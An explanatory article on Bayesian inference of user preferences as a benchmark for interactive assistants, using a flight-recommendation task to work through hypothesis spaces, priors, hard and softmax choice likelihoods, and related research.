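# Bayesian inference of user preferences as a standard for interactive assistants

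## The problem of learning what a user wants from choices

Bayesian inference of user preferences is a method for computer systems to learn what a person wants from the person's choices. The system holds a list of preferences the person might have and gives each a probability. After every choice, it revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Researchers in decision analysis, machine learning and psychology have worked with versions of the method. When the list is short, a computer can calculate the probabilities exactly, which shows how much can be learned from the choices. This makes the method useful as a standard for judging language models and people doing the same task.

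Suppose a traveller books flights through an automated assistant. The assistant shows three options: A is cheap and slow, B is expensive and fast, and C is in between. The traveller picks A. Next month the assistant will have to recommend one of three different flights. The choice of A most obviously suggests that the traveller likes cheap flights, but someone who enjoys long flights and never looks at the price would also have picked it.

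The assistant needs a way to represent what a traveller might want. A *reward function* gives each option a number for how much a given user likes it. The simplest kind multiplies each feature of the option by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose flights have only two features, price and duration, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A weight of -1 on price means the user wants a low price, 1 means the user wants a high price, and 0 means the user doesn't care about price. If each weight can be -1, 0 or 1, there are nine combinations, or eight if we leave out the user who cares about neither feature. These eight reward functions are the *hypothesis space*, the set of reward functions the assistant considers possible. The three flights shown to the traveller are the *option set*.

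| Flight | Price | Duration | Users who would pick it (weight on price, weight on duration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | (-1, 0), (-1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0, -1), (1, -1), (1, 0) |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | (-1, -1) |

Before the traveller picks anything, the assistant gives each of the eight users a probability of 1/8. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. The *likelihood* is the probability that a user with a given reward function would make the choice the assistant saw. If users always take the flight with the highest reward, the likelihood of picking A is 1 for the four users in the first row and 0 for everyone else. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities the assistant holds after taking the choice into account, and Bayes' rule gives it:

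$$P(\theta \mid c, O) = \frac{P(c \mid \theta, O)\,P(\theta)}{P(c \mid O)}$$

Here θ is a reward function, c is the choice and O is the option set. The denominator is the probability of that choice averaged over all the users on the list, which is 4/8 for flight A. So for the user who cares only about a low price, the posterior is (1 × 1/8) ÷ (4/8) = 1/4.

The other three users in the first row also end up at 1/4. One of them likes high prices but also likes long flights, and A is long enough to make up for its low price. So choosing the cheapest flight does not establish that the traveller wants to save money. Choosing C would have shown that the traveller wants cheap, short flights, since only a user with both preferences would choose it. How much an assistant can learn therefore depends on which flights were on offer as well as on what the traveller chose. It also depends on the prior,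 and equal starting probabilities ignore the fact that few real travellers want a longer flight. After the next choice, the assistant repeats the calculation with the posterior from this round as its new prior.

### The flight task

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; since published in *Nature Communications*) tests language models on a larger version of this situation. Each flight has a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The number of stops takes three values and each of the other features takes eleven, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, which makes 3,993 possible flights. The language model reads the flights as ordinary text, so a duration of 0.9 becomes "16 hr 6 min".

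The users are simulated, and each has a weight of -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on every feature, representing a strong or weak preference for low values, no preference, or a weak or strong preference for high values. Four features with five possible weights each give 625 combinations, or 624 after excluding the user with no preferences. The user calculates the reward of each flight on offer and chooses the flight with the highest, breaking ties at random.

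An interaction lasts five rounds. In each round the assistant and the user see the same three flights, and the assistant recommends one. The user then says whether the recommendation was right and, if not, which flight was. Because the reply always reveals the user's choice, the assistant learns as much from a bad recommendation as from a good one, and it has no reason to recommend a flight just to see how the user reacts. It cannot ask questions or influence which flights come up, so it can only infer the user's preferences from the choices it observes.

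After each round, Qiu and colleagues score the assistant on 100 new option sets rather than on those five recommendations. Its *accuracy* is the share of the new sets for which it recommends the flight the user would choose. The assistant gets no feedback on these sets, and they are kept out of the main conversation, so it does not see them in later rounds. Guessing among three flights would give an accuracy of about 33%, so a single recommendation would be a noisy measure. Testing 100 sets shows fairly well whether the assistant has learned something about the user that carries over to flights it has not seen.

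Alongside the language models, Qiu and colleagues ran an ordinary program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by giving every reward function a probability of 1/624. After each round, it removes the reward functions under which the user would have picked a different flight and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1 again. It recommends the flight that scores highest under the average of the remaining reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Its accuracy is 58% after one round and 81% after five.

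The program is meant to serve as an ideal, but its accuracy of 81% depends on how much the evidence reveals as well as on how good its reasoning is. Five choices among three flights can come out in only 3⁵ = 243 different ways, and there are 624 users, so some users with different preferences will have made exactly the same five choices. However well an assistant reasons, it cannot distinguish these users by their choices alone.

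This is also why Qiu and colleagues kept the setting so simple. Anyone who knows a simulated user's weights can work out which flight that user would choose. It is much harder to know what an assistant should recommend after seeing only two choices. If a language model scores 50% at that point, the score alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned badly or the two choices revealed very little. With 624 reward functions, a computer can go through them all and calculate an answer. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a plain-language account of the work, gives the same reason, explaining that the Bayesian strategy is difficult even to specify in most real situations but easy to run in this one.

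The advantage disappears quickly as the setting becomes more realistic. With eight features instead of four, the same five weights give 390,624 reward functions, so Qiu and colleagues drew a random sample of at most 1,000. They also tried a shopping task with real products, in which a user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. They could not construct a Bayesian Assistant for this task because the space of possible wishes is large and hard to write down. Instead, they used language models trained directly on the shopping data as a ceiling. This ceiling is weaker because nobody knows how far those models fall short of the best possible result.

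The flight task's simplicity also has a drawback. The simulated users never make a careless choice or change their minds, and Qiu and colleagues state that these users do not capture the complexity of real people. The task can still show whether an assistant draws the right conclusions from clean evidence. That ability is worth measuring by itself, and the language models in the study were considerably worse at it than the Bayesian Assistant.

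### Where the idea comes from

Most parts of the flight task were already in FLIGHTPREF, a dataset that Lin, Fried and colleagues collected from pairs of online workers for *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022). One worker played the user and received a secret reward function, which had the same five possible weights as in the flight task but covered eight features. The other played the assistant. In each of six rounds, both saw three flights, and the user described the flight they wanted in their own words, for instance "one stop that is short". From the second round on, the assistant could either book a flight or ask for another description, and earned more by guessing right without help. Lin and colleagues then tested their own models as the assistant on 1,000 random option sets, using the posterior mean to estimate what the user wanted.

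Inferring preferences is harder when users describe their choices in words. A user who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may mention the airline only to identify the flight. Lin and colleagues' best model treated each message as evidence of both the flight the user wanted and the user's preferences. Its accuracy was 59.1%, against 52.8% for a version that used only the flight the message identified. In Qiu and colleagues' setup, users simply reveal which flight they want. This loses the information in users' wording, but it also removes the need to model how people talk, and so removes much of the doubt about the correct posterior.

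The version that looks only at the flight belongs to an older line of research, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour instead of finding good behaviour for a given reward function, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the first algorithms for this problem. As with the traveller's choice of flight A, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gave a small example in which an agent moves among four states and keeps returning to one of them. A high reward in that state would explain the behaviour, but so would a high reward in either of two others. Ramachandran and Amir concluded that the output should be a probability distribution over reward functions, with the agent's actions as the evidence that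 updates a prior.

Ramachandran and Amir assumed that an agent is more likely to choose better actions but can make mistakes, with a parameter for how much confidence to place in its ability to choose well. They also proved that an assistant unsure of the reward function loses the least reward on average by acting as if the mean of its posterior were the true reward function. The Bayesian Assistant recommends flights in the same way.

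The idea of putting probabilities on what someone wants is older than either paper. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied it to prenatal testing. The tests can detect a chromosomal abnormality such as Down's syndrome, but they raise the risk of miscarriage, so the right decision depends heavily on how each woman weighs those outcomes. Clinicians had often assumed that everyone had the same values, which led them to recommend testing for all women over 35. The model had 108 outcomes, so asking each woman to rate them all would have taken far too long.

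So Chajewska and colleagues treated the woman's utility function (the older name for a reward function) as an unknown quantity with a prior, which they estimated from the answers of 51 pregnant women in an earlier study. Their program then asked standard questions about whether she would take a given outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes at given odds. Each answer is a hypothetical choice between two options, and it rules out part of the range of possible utilities. The program picked the question with the greatest expected improvement to the decision and stopped once the expected loss from its current recommendation was small enough. At the looser of two stopping thresholds, it needed between two and four questions on average. Being able to pick its own questions gives the program a considerable advantage over the assistant in the flight task, which can only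 learn from whatever flights turn up.

Psychologists arrived at the same mathematics while studying how people work out what others like. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) opens with the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant, but if it was also the only box with a cookie, perhaps she just wanted the cookie. Earlier theories explained these judgements with a checklist of cues, such as whether the chosen item also appears in the rejected options, but had no clear rule for cases in which the cues disagree. Jern and colleagues replaced the checklist with one assumption, that people tend to choose what they like better, and used Bayes' rule to infer preferences from choices.

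In a worked example from Jern and colleagues, a person picks candy X over candies A and B. Each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to that person, which gives eight hypotheses, and the prior probability that X is worth 2 is 40%. The choice raises that probability only to 56%, partly because the model allows people to pick something other than their favourite. To test the approach, Jern and colleagues had students rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. The rank correlation between the model's order and the students' average order was 0.98 for candies. It was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on the version of the model, when the items were electric shocks and the question was which one the person minded least.

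Jern and colleagues used Bayes' rule to describe how people reason, so a mismatch would have counted against their model. Qiu and colleagues use it as a normative benchmark, comparing how a language model or a person reasons with how one should reason under stated assumptions. In the flight task, they assume the 624 reward functions, an equal prior over them, and users who always take the flight they like best. A mismatch there counts against the reasoner, provided one accepts those assumptions and the much-debated arguments for Bayes' rule as a norm.

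## Which preferences are considered possible, and how likely each is at the start

Before a Bayesian assistant observes any of the user's choices, its designer has to decide which reward functions to consider possible and how probable each one is at the start. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by a likelihood, so a reward function that is left out, which in effect starts at zero, stays at zero whatever the user chooses.

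In symbols, the reward functions that Qiu and colleagues used in the flight task are:

$$r(o;\theta) = \theta^{\top}\phi(o) = \sum_{j=1}^{4}\theta_j\,\phi_j(o)$$

Here φ(o) lists flight o's four feature values, θ lists the user's four weights, and r is the reward. Each weight can be -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives the 5⁴ - 1 = 624 possible reward functions. These are symmetric, so for every possible user there is another with the opposite preferences. Of the 624 users, 250 prefer expensive flights and 250 prefer long ones. Only 40 want the combination most people would expect, a cheap, short flight with few stops.

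Some ordinary preferences are missing from the list. If three flights differ only in leaving at 6 am, 2 pm and 10 pm, no user on the list likes the 2 pm flight best, though many real travellers would, because reward changes along a straight line from early to late. Each feature also counts separately, so an extra stop lowers a user's reward by the same amount on a short flight as on a long one. And because every extra dollar has the same effect, no user can have a budget that makes all fares under $400 equally acceptable and rules out anything above that.

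The grid is coarse even for linear preferences. If a user cares about two features, neither weight can be more than twice the other. This leaves out a traveller who looks mainly at price and uses duration only to choose between options with similar prices.

A designer can include some of these preferences by adding features. If "hours from midday" is a feature, someone who likes midday flights has a negative weight on it. But each new feature makes the list about five times as long.

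### Users who always make the same choices

The list also contains fewer distinct preferences than it seems to, because different weights can represent the same preferences. Multiplying all of a user's weights by the same positive number multiplies every reward by that number, so the best flight and any ties stay the same. In the small example with flights A, B and C, the user with weights (-1, 1) wants a low price and a long flight, and has rewards of 0.7 for A, -0.8 for B and -0.1 for C. Halving both weights gives 0.35, -0.4 and -0.05, and A is still the best. Choices can therefore reveal the direction of θ but not its length.

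Qiu and colleagues note in an appendix that a user with -1 on all four features always prefers the same flights as a user with -0.5 on all four. The Bayesian Assistant still counts them as two users. There are 3⁴ - 1 = 80 such pairs, because each user whose weights are all -1, 0 or 1 (excluding all zeros) has a counterpart on the grid with weights half as large. Doubling or halving is the only scaling that turns one user on the grid into another, so there are no other pairs. Even after thousands of choices, the assistant can therefore tell apart at most 624 - 80 = 544 types of user.

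The duplicated types are the users whose preferences are all equally strong, including everyone who cares about only one feature, because a strong preference for cheap flights alone leads to the same choices as a weak one. A prior that treats the 624 reward functions equally gives these 80 types 160/624 = 25.6% of the probability. If every type counted equally, they would get 80/544 = 14.7%. So a traveller who cares only about price starts out twice as probable as one who cares strongly about price and weakly about duration, and this ratio doesn't change as long as both fit the observed choices.

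### Why no prior is neutral

Both priors spread probability equally, and it isn't obvious which of them should be called "uniform". The usual argument for either one is the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named. Under this principle, alternatives should all have the same probability if there is no known reason to favour one of them. But somebody has to decide what the alternatives are before applying it.

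When all possibilities are treated as equally likely, the resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2. A side under half a foot means a face under a quarter of a square foot, so if all face areas up to one square foot are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. Puzzles of this kind go back to the mathematician Joseph Bertrand in 1889.

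The starting probabilities for travellers also depend on how we list the possible users. In the small example, two of the eight users ignore price, so the probability that the traveller ignores price is 25%. If we also allow weights of -0.5 and 0.5, four of 24 users ignore price, and the probability falls to 16.7%. If we then merge the users who always choose alike, two of the remaining 16 types ignore price, and it falls to 12.5%, although we have learned nothing about the traveller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general form of this objection from the probability theorist Terrence Fine: someone who is ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about its subdivisions, but assigning equal probabilities within each gives different answers.

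The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring the same probabilities in any two problems where we have the same knowledge. In the flight task this seems to favour counting the 544 types, because listing a traveller a second time with halved weights adds no knowledge. But the number 544 depends on allowing five possible values for each weight, and a finer grid would produce a different set with a different mix of preferences. Letting the weights vary continuously and treating all directions equally doesn't settle the matter either. If we measure price against a range twice as wide, the same travellers need price weights twice as large, and their directions change.

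Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that Jaynes's solution fails and that the paradox still refutes the general principle. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that indifference works well enough in everyday cases, such as a prize behind one of three doors. An equal prior also suits the flight task. Qiu and colleagues created the 624 users and tested each equally often, so the prior accurately describes the population, duplicates included. Lin and colleagues justified their equal prior in the same way, since they had drawn the reward functions at random. They left for future work a "natural prior" in which people tend to like cheaper flights.

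This justification only works in a simulation. In other settings, it helps to look at what a prior implies about choices. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, argue that the influence of a prior can only be judged together with the likelihood. For example, the duplicated users are indistinguishable if users always choose the best flight. But if users sometimes choose a worse flight, and do so more often when the rewards are close together, the user with halved weights makes more mistakes, and 624 is the correct count of distinct users.

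A prior that gives equal probability to different weights can still make some choices much more likely than others. In the small example, the eight possible users have equal prior probability, but four would pick flight A, three would pick B and only one would pick C, the in-between flight. The assistant therefore starts with a probability of just 12.5% that the traveller would pick C.

### What real travellers want

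A realistic prior can greatly change what an assistant concludes from a single choice. Suppose that in the small example, each user who wants a long flight starts out a tenth as probable as each of the others. When the traveller picks A, the same four users remain possible, but the user who cares only about a low price now has a probability of 77% instead of 25%. The overall probability that the traveller wants a low price is 85% instead of 50%. This prior makes the inference more accurate for most travellers, but less accurate for those who enjoy long flights.

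Qiu and colleagues asked 500 online participants to rate their preferences for the four flight features on a scale from 1 to 5. Most said they preferred cheaper flights, and some of the 624 reward functions were considerably more common than others, so an equal prior is clearly wrong for this group. An equal prior also gives the Bayesian Assistant no basis for its first recommendation, because the positive and negative weights cancel out. The average reward function is zero on every feature, and all flights score the same.

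Qiu and colleagues prompted two Google models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate a user's flight preferences before seeing any of the user's choices. Gemini's estimates were spread fairly widely but leaned towards cheap, short and early flights, which plausibly matches what most flyers prefer. Gemma gave a high probability to "no preference" for most features, and the only preference it clearly predicted was a moderate one for fewer stops.

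Accuracy scores depend partly on these expectations. Across all 624 simulated users, Gemma without extra training has an accuracy of 37%, barely above chance. When Qiu and colleagues kept only the simulated users whose reward functions a human participant had stated, its accuracy rose to around 60%. It rose because these users' preferences were closer to what Gemma already expected, not because Gemma learned more from their choices. A test on typical users can therefore make a model look adaptive when it has little more than a good prior.

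It is less clear what Gemma's prior is. van Steenkiste and Linzen say language models often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. That is hard to reconcile with Gemma's stated prior, which includes no particular expectation about price. Qiu and colleagues warn that the prior a model states may differ from the one it uses to make recommendations, and they consider their explanation only partly supported for Gemma. Still, Gemma's recommendations were less accurate for users whose preferences were further from its stated prior. Its final accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance between a user's rescaled reward function and the average of that prior, over distances of up to about two units.

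### Priors from surveys and from language models

The established way to get a realistic prior is to learn it from other people, as the prenatal testing program did with its 51 earlier patients. A *hierarchical Bayes* model assumes that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution across the population. It estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from earlier users' choices, then uses the result as the prior for the next user. It can also shift the centre according to known facts about the user, such as age or income. This method requires choice data from similar people doing a similar task, which a new service does not have.

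Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, get the prior from a language model instead. They describe the choice to the model, with or without a short profile of the person, and ask for trade-offs in familiar units. For a choice between a train, a car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground line in Switzerland, they ask how many francs the traveller would pay to save an hour. This is sensible because the ratio between two weights has natural units, unlike a single weight. If the answer is 30 francs an hour, or half a franc a minute, the weights can be -0.5 for each minute of travel and -1 for each franc.

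Arcanjo and colleagues rescale the features to make them comparable, then centre a bell-shaped prior on these weights, with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight. An ordinary Bayesian program then updates the prior with each new choice, without further use of the language model. Their main model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model.

They tested the method on seven public survey datasets. Six record choices between hypothetical options, and the seventh records real trips in London. From each dataset they set aside 100 people and predicted choices the program had not seen. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions before the program had seen any of the person's choices. The first column uses a prior centred on zero, and the last uses a prior from a hierarchical Bayes model fitted to all the other people in the dataset.

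| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model, no profile | Language model with profile | Population prior with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| New cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
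| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

With a profile, the language model's prior beat the uninformed one on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. Some of the largest gains somewhat overstate its advantage, since the uninformed prior did worse than chance on Swissmetro and the London trips. Arcanjo and colleagues explain that averaging predictions over a prior centred on zero favours options with extreme features, which is also why flight C does so badly in the small example. The language model's prior may also partly reflect published analyses of the same surveys, since the datasets are public.

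The profile itself improved accuracy for Swissmetro, the London trips and beer. It lowered accuracy on the other four datasets, though only the drop for credit cards was statistically significant. Most of the value came instead from knowing what people in general want from a car or a credit card.

The language model's prior also loses its advantage over the uninformed prior quickly. For London trips, electric cars and beer, the gap in accuracy closed after a single observed choice. For new cars in China, it shrank to between 1 and 3 points. On the remaining three datasets, the language model's prior was still 2 to 4 points ahead at the last step that all users reached. The advantage lasted longer in log-loss, a score that also penalises confident wrong predictions.

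Arcanjo and colleagues also estimated how many people one would have to survey to get a population prior as good as the language model's. Measured by log-loss, it took about 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset. Measured by accuracy, it took about 6 at most, except for the beer dataset, where the estimate was 65, with a plausible range of 19 to 432. A company that can survey a few dozen customers therefore has little reason to ask a language model for a prior.

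A prior also needs the right spread, because one that is too narrow makes the program slow to learn. Arcanjo and colleagues asked the language model for a plausible range around each trade-off in the Swissmetro data and used that as the spread. At the start this worked about as well as the fixed spread. After six choices, however, log-loss had improved only from 0.883 to 0.842, compared with 0.853 to 0.624 with the fixed spread. They had to make the stated ranges about 16 times wider before the program learned as fast.

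*Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions* describes a similar problem in regression analysis, where three language models each proposed several priors and rated their confidence in them. The more confident priors were often a worse match than the vaguer ones. A language model can evidently give a reasonable guess about the average customer, but the designer should decide how far an individual may differ from that average.

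## How a choice changes the probabilities

Once the designer has settled on a list of reward functions and their starting probabilities, the rest of the update is arithmetic. Each time the user makes a choice, the assistant takes four steps:

1. For each reward function on the list, calculate the likelihood of the choice the user made.
2. Multiply each likelihood by the reward function's current probability.
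3. Add up these products.
4. Divide each product by the sum. The results are the new probabilities, and the assistant uses them in step 2 after the next choice.

The sum in step 3 is the denominator in Bayes' rule. Step 4 divides every reward function's probability by this sum, which rescales the probabilities without changing their ratios. Computing the rewards for one round of the flight task takes 624 × 3 × 4 = 7,488 multiplications, which is very little work for a computer.

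Only the first step involves an assumption about people. The designer has to assume how users with given preferences choose, and different assumptions can lead to quite different conclusions from the same choice.

### When users always pick the best flight

The hard-choice likelihood assumes that users always take the flight with the highest reward. Suppose the assistant knows nothing about a new traveller, so it gives each of the same eight possible users a probability of 1/8. The traveller sees three flights with these prices and durations: A (0.1, 0.9), B (0.9, 0.2) and C (0.4, 0.4).

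| User (weight on price, weight on duration) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (-1, -1) | -1.0 | -1.1 | -0.8 | C |
| (-1, 0) | -0.1 | -0.9 | -0.4 | A |
| (-1, 1) | 0.8 | -0.7 | 0.0 | A |
| (0, -1) | -0.9 | -0.2 | -0.4 | B |
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | A |
| (1, -1) | -0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | B |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | B |
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | B |

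If the traveller picks A, the likelihood is 1 for (-1, 0), (-1, 1) and (0, 1), and 0 for the other five. The products in step 2 are 1/8 for those three users and 0 for the rest. They add up to 3/8, so each of the three gets a probability of 1/3. Picking B would leave four users at 1/4 each. Picking C would identify the traveller, since only the user who wants a cheap, short flight likes C best.

With this likelihood, the Bayesian Assistant updates by ruling out the preferences that are inconsistent with the user's choice. Choosing A doesn't change the relative probabilities of the three that remain, even though A beats the next-best flight by 0.8 for (-1, 1) and by only 0.3 for (-1, 0).

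Elimination is also permanent, so one careless click can rule out a traveller's true reward function. If the choices contradict every user on the list, the sum in step 3 is zero and the division is undefined. Neither problem occurs with the simulated users in the flight task, because they never make mistakes.

### Why the order of the rounds doesn't matter

Suppose the same traveller also chooses from the earlier set, with flights at (0.2, 0.9), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4), and takes the first. That choice alone leaves four of the eight users: the three that remained above and (1, 1). If the assistant sees this choice first, it is left with four users, and then three after the choice from the new set. If it sees the choice from the new set first, it is left with three users, and the second choice eliminates none of them. In either order, the three users end with a probability of 1/3 each.

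This holds for any number of rounds and for any likelihood of this kind. Repeating the four steps n times gives

$$P(\theta \mid c_1,\dots,c_n, O_1,\dots,O_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid \theta, O_i)$$

where the symbol ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1". A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. The amount the assistant learns from one particular choice does depend on what it already knows, but the final probabilities don't.

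In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) ran the flight task with the first four rounds in their original order and then in shuffled order. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy in the fifth round was 81.1% both times. Because the assistant is an exact program, this only confirms that its code works. The test is more informative for a language model, which reads the rounds as text and could be affected by their order.

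The result assumes that the user's weights stay the same and that each choice depends only on those weights and the flights on offer in that round. If the weights drift, a choice from last week is better evidence about next week than a choice from last year, so the assistant should count recent choices more heavily. A traveller who tends to accept the assistant's recommendation violates the second assumption, because the recommendation depends on earlier rounds. The likelihood would then have to account for the recommendation.

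### When users sometimes pick a worse flight

People do sometimes take a flight that isn't their favourite, and they are more likely to do so when two flights are almost equally good. The softmax likelihood allows for this:

$$P(c \mid \theta, O) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c;\theta)}}{\sum_{o \in O} e^{\beta\, r(o;\theta)}}$$

The parameter β describes how reliably the user picks the better option. If one flight's reward is higher than another's by d, the user is e^(βd) times as likely to pick it. With β = 5, an advantage of 0.1 makes a flight 1.6 times as likely to be picked, and an advantage of 0.8 makes it 55 times as likely.

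In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the general form of this rule from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, part of the manual for the statistics program Stata, gives an example in which people are twice as likely to go by car as to walk. If a bus becomes available and people take it 25% of the time, the axiom implies that they go by car 50% of the time and walk 25% of the time. The axiom also implies that every option has a positive score and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total score. Using e^(βr) as the score gives the softmax formula. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

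The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula from different assumptions. McFadden (1976) explains in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested in 1927 that people's valuations vary randomly from one occasion to the next and that they pick the option they value most at the time. In the modern version, the user adds a random amount ε to the reward of each option. If these amounts are independent and the probability that ε is less than y is exp(-e^(-y)), the choices follow the softmax formula exactly. No other distribution of independent, identically distributed amounts produces it. A large β means that the random amounts are small compared with the rewards. McFadden later recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he had turned these ideas into a practical method and applied it in 1971 to how people travelled in Pittsburgh.

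The random amounts can represent one person's fluctuating tastes or fixed differences in taste across a population. McFadden points out that the two are formally equivalent if each person makes a single choice, but an assistant sees the same person choose many times. If the traveller is careless, the errors are independent from round to round, and the assistant is right to multiply the likelihoods. If the traveller always favours an airline that isn't among the features, the same apparent error recurs, and the assistant wrongly counts it as new evidence each time.

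### The same choice with softmax

The table shows how the assistant's probabilities change under the softmax likelihood when the traveller picks flight A from the set A (0.1, 0.9), B (0.9, 0.2), C (0.4, 0.4). The second column gives the probability that each user would pick A when β = 5. The remaining columns give the posterior for that value of β and for three others, including the limit in which users always pick the best flight.

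| User | Probability of picking A, β = 5 | Posterior, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 5 | Posterior, β = 20 | Posterior, always the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (-1, 1) | 0.981 | 21.7% | 29.9% | 31.9% | 33.3% |
| (0, 1) | 0.899 | 17.3% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 33.3% |
| (-1, 0) | 0.806 | 16.6% | 24.5% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| (1, 1) | 0.331 | 12.4% | 10.1% | 3.8% | 0% |
| (-1, -1) | 0.231 | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
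| (0, -1) | 0.022 | 7.8% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| (1, 0) | 0.017 | 7.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| (1, -1) | 0.001 | 4.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |

With β = 5, the three users who were not eliminated are still the most probable, but no longer equally so. The user who wants a cheap, long flight is the most probable of the three because A suits that user by the widest margin, so that user would almost certainly pick A.

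The user who likes both high prices and long flights also remains possible, with a probability of 10%. For this user, B has a reward of 1.1 and A has 1.0, so they would pick A about a third of the time. Elimination can't take this into account, so it gives both (1, 1) and (1, -1) a probability of zero, even though the (1, -1) user would have had to give up a flight worth 0.7 for one worth -0.8.

As β grows, the posterior approaches the result of elimination. The probability falls most slowly for users who lost out by the least. At β = 20, the user who lost out by 0.1 still has a probability of 3.8%, and the one who lost out by 0.2 has 0.6%. At β = 0, users pick at random, so the choice leaves the prior unchanged. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, derives both limits.

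The two likelihoods also differ when a choice repeats. If the traveller sees the same three flights again and picks A again, elimination rules out no more users. With softmax and β = 5, the probability of (1, 1) falls from 10% to 4%, because a user who slightly prefers B is unlikely to pass it over twice. The probability of (-1, 1) rises from 30% to 37%. A long run of consistent choices therefore shows both the direction and the strength of a preference.

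Softmax can't separate the strength of a preference from the reliability of the user, because doubling all the weights has the same effect on choices as doubling β, the reliability parameter. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory slides fix β at 1, so the estimated weights include its effect, and warn that a parameter can exist even if the data can't reveal it. In the flight task, the weights come from a fixed grid, so a designer who used softmax would have to choose β.

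Lin and colleagues wrote their model with a softmax and then set β to infinity, because the people in their game mostly described the best flight. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a film recommender that uses the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10. During development, this setting and a change to the range of possible weights together raised the Bayesian program's success rate from 0.29 to 0.42. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from β. A value that works for films might not work for flights, because the effect of β depends on the size of the rewards.

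Luce's axiom has a well-known flaw in how it handles nearly identical options. In McFadden's example, people are equally likely to choose a bicycle or a pony. If a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour, one would expect half of them to still choose the pony and the other half to split between the two bicycles. But the axiom keeps the odds between the pony and each bicycle even, so all three must have a probability of 1/3.

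The flaw also affects what an assistant infers. If the airline lists flight B twice, the softmax probability that a (1, 1) user picks A drops from 33% to 21%. If the traveller then picks A, the posterior probability that they are a (1, 1) user is 7% instead of 10%, even though they have turned down the same kinds of flight. McFadden thought the most promising remedy was a model in which the random amounts are correlated for similar options, but in 1976 the calculations were impractical with more than four options.

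### Adding logarithms instead of multiplying

With many rounds, the products in the update become extremely small. If a user would make each observed choice with probability 1/3, the product over about 680 choices is smaller than the smallest positive number in double-precision arithmetic, and the computer rounds it to zero. This can happen to every hypothesis at once, including the true one, if the program multiplies all the likelihoods before rescaling.

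Programs avoid this by storing the logarithm of each probability and adding the logarithms of the likelihoods. In the example with β = 5, all eight users start at ln(1/8) = -2.079. The choice of A adds -0.019 for (-1, 1), giving -2.098, and -1.104 for (1, 1), giving -3.184. The logarithms stay manageable even after thousands of rounds.

To get back to probabilities, the program first subtracts the largest of the eight totals from all of them. This puts the leading user, (-1, 1), at 0 and (1, 1) at about -1.09. Their exponentials are 1 and 0.34, and dividing by the sum over all eight users, 3.35, gives 30% and 10% as before. The subtraction doesn't affect the answer because it cancels out in the division. It also works inside the softmax formula, where a large β could otherwise produce exponentials too big for the computer to store.

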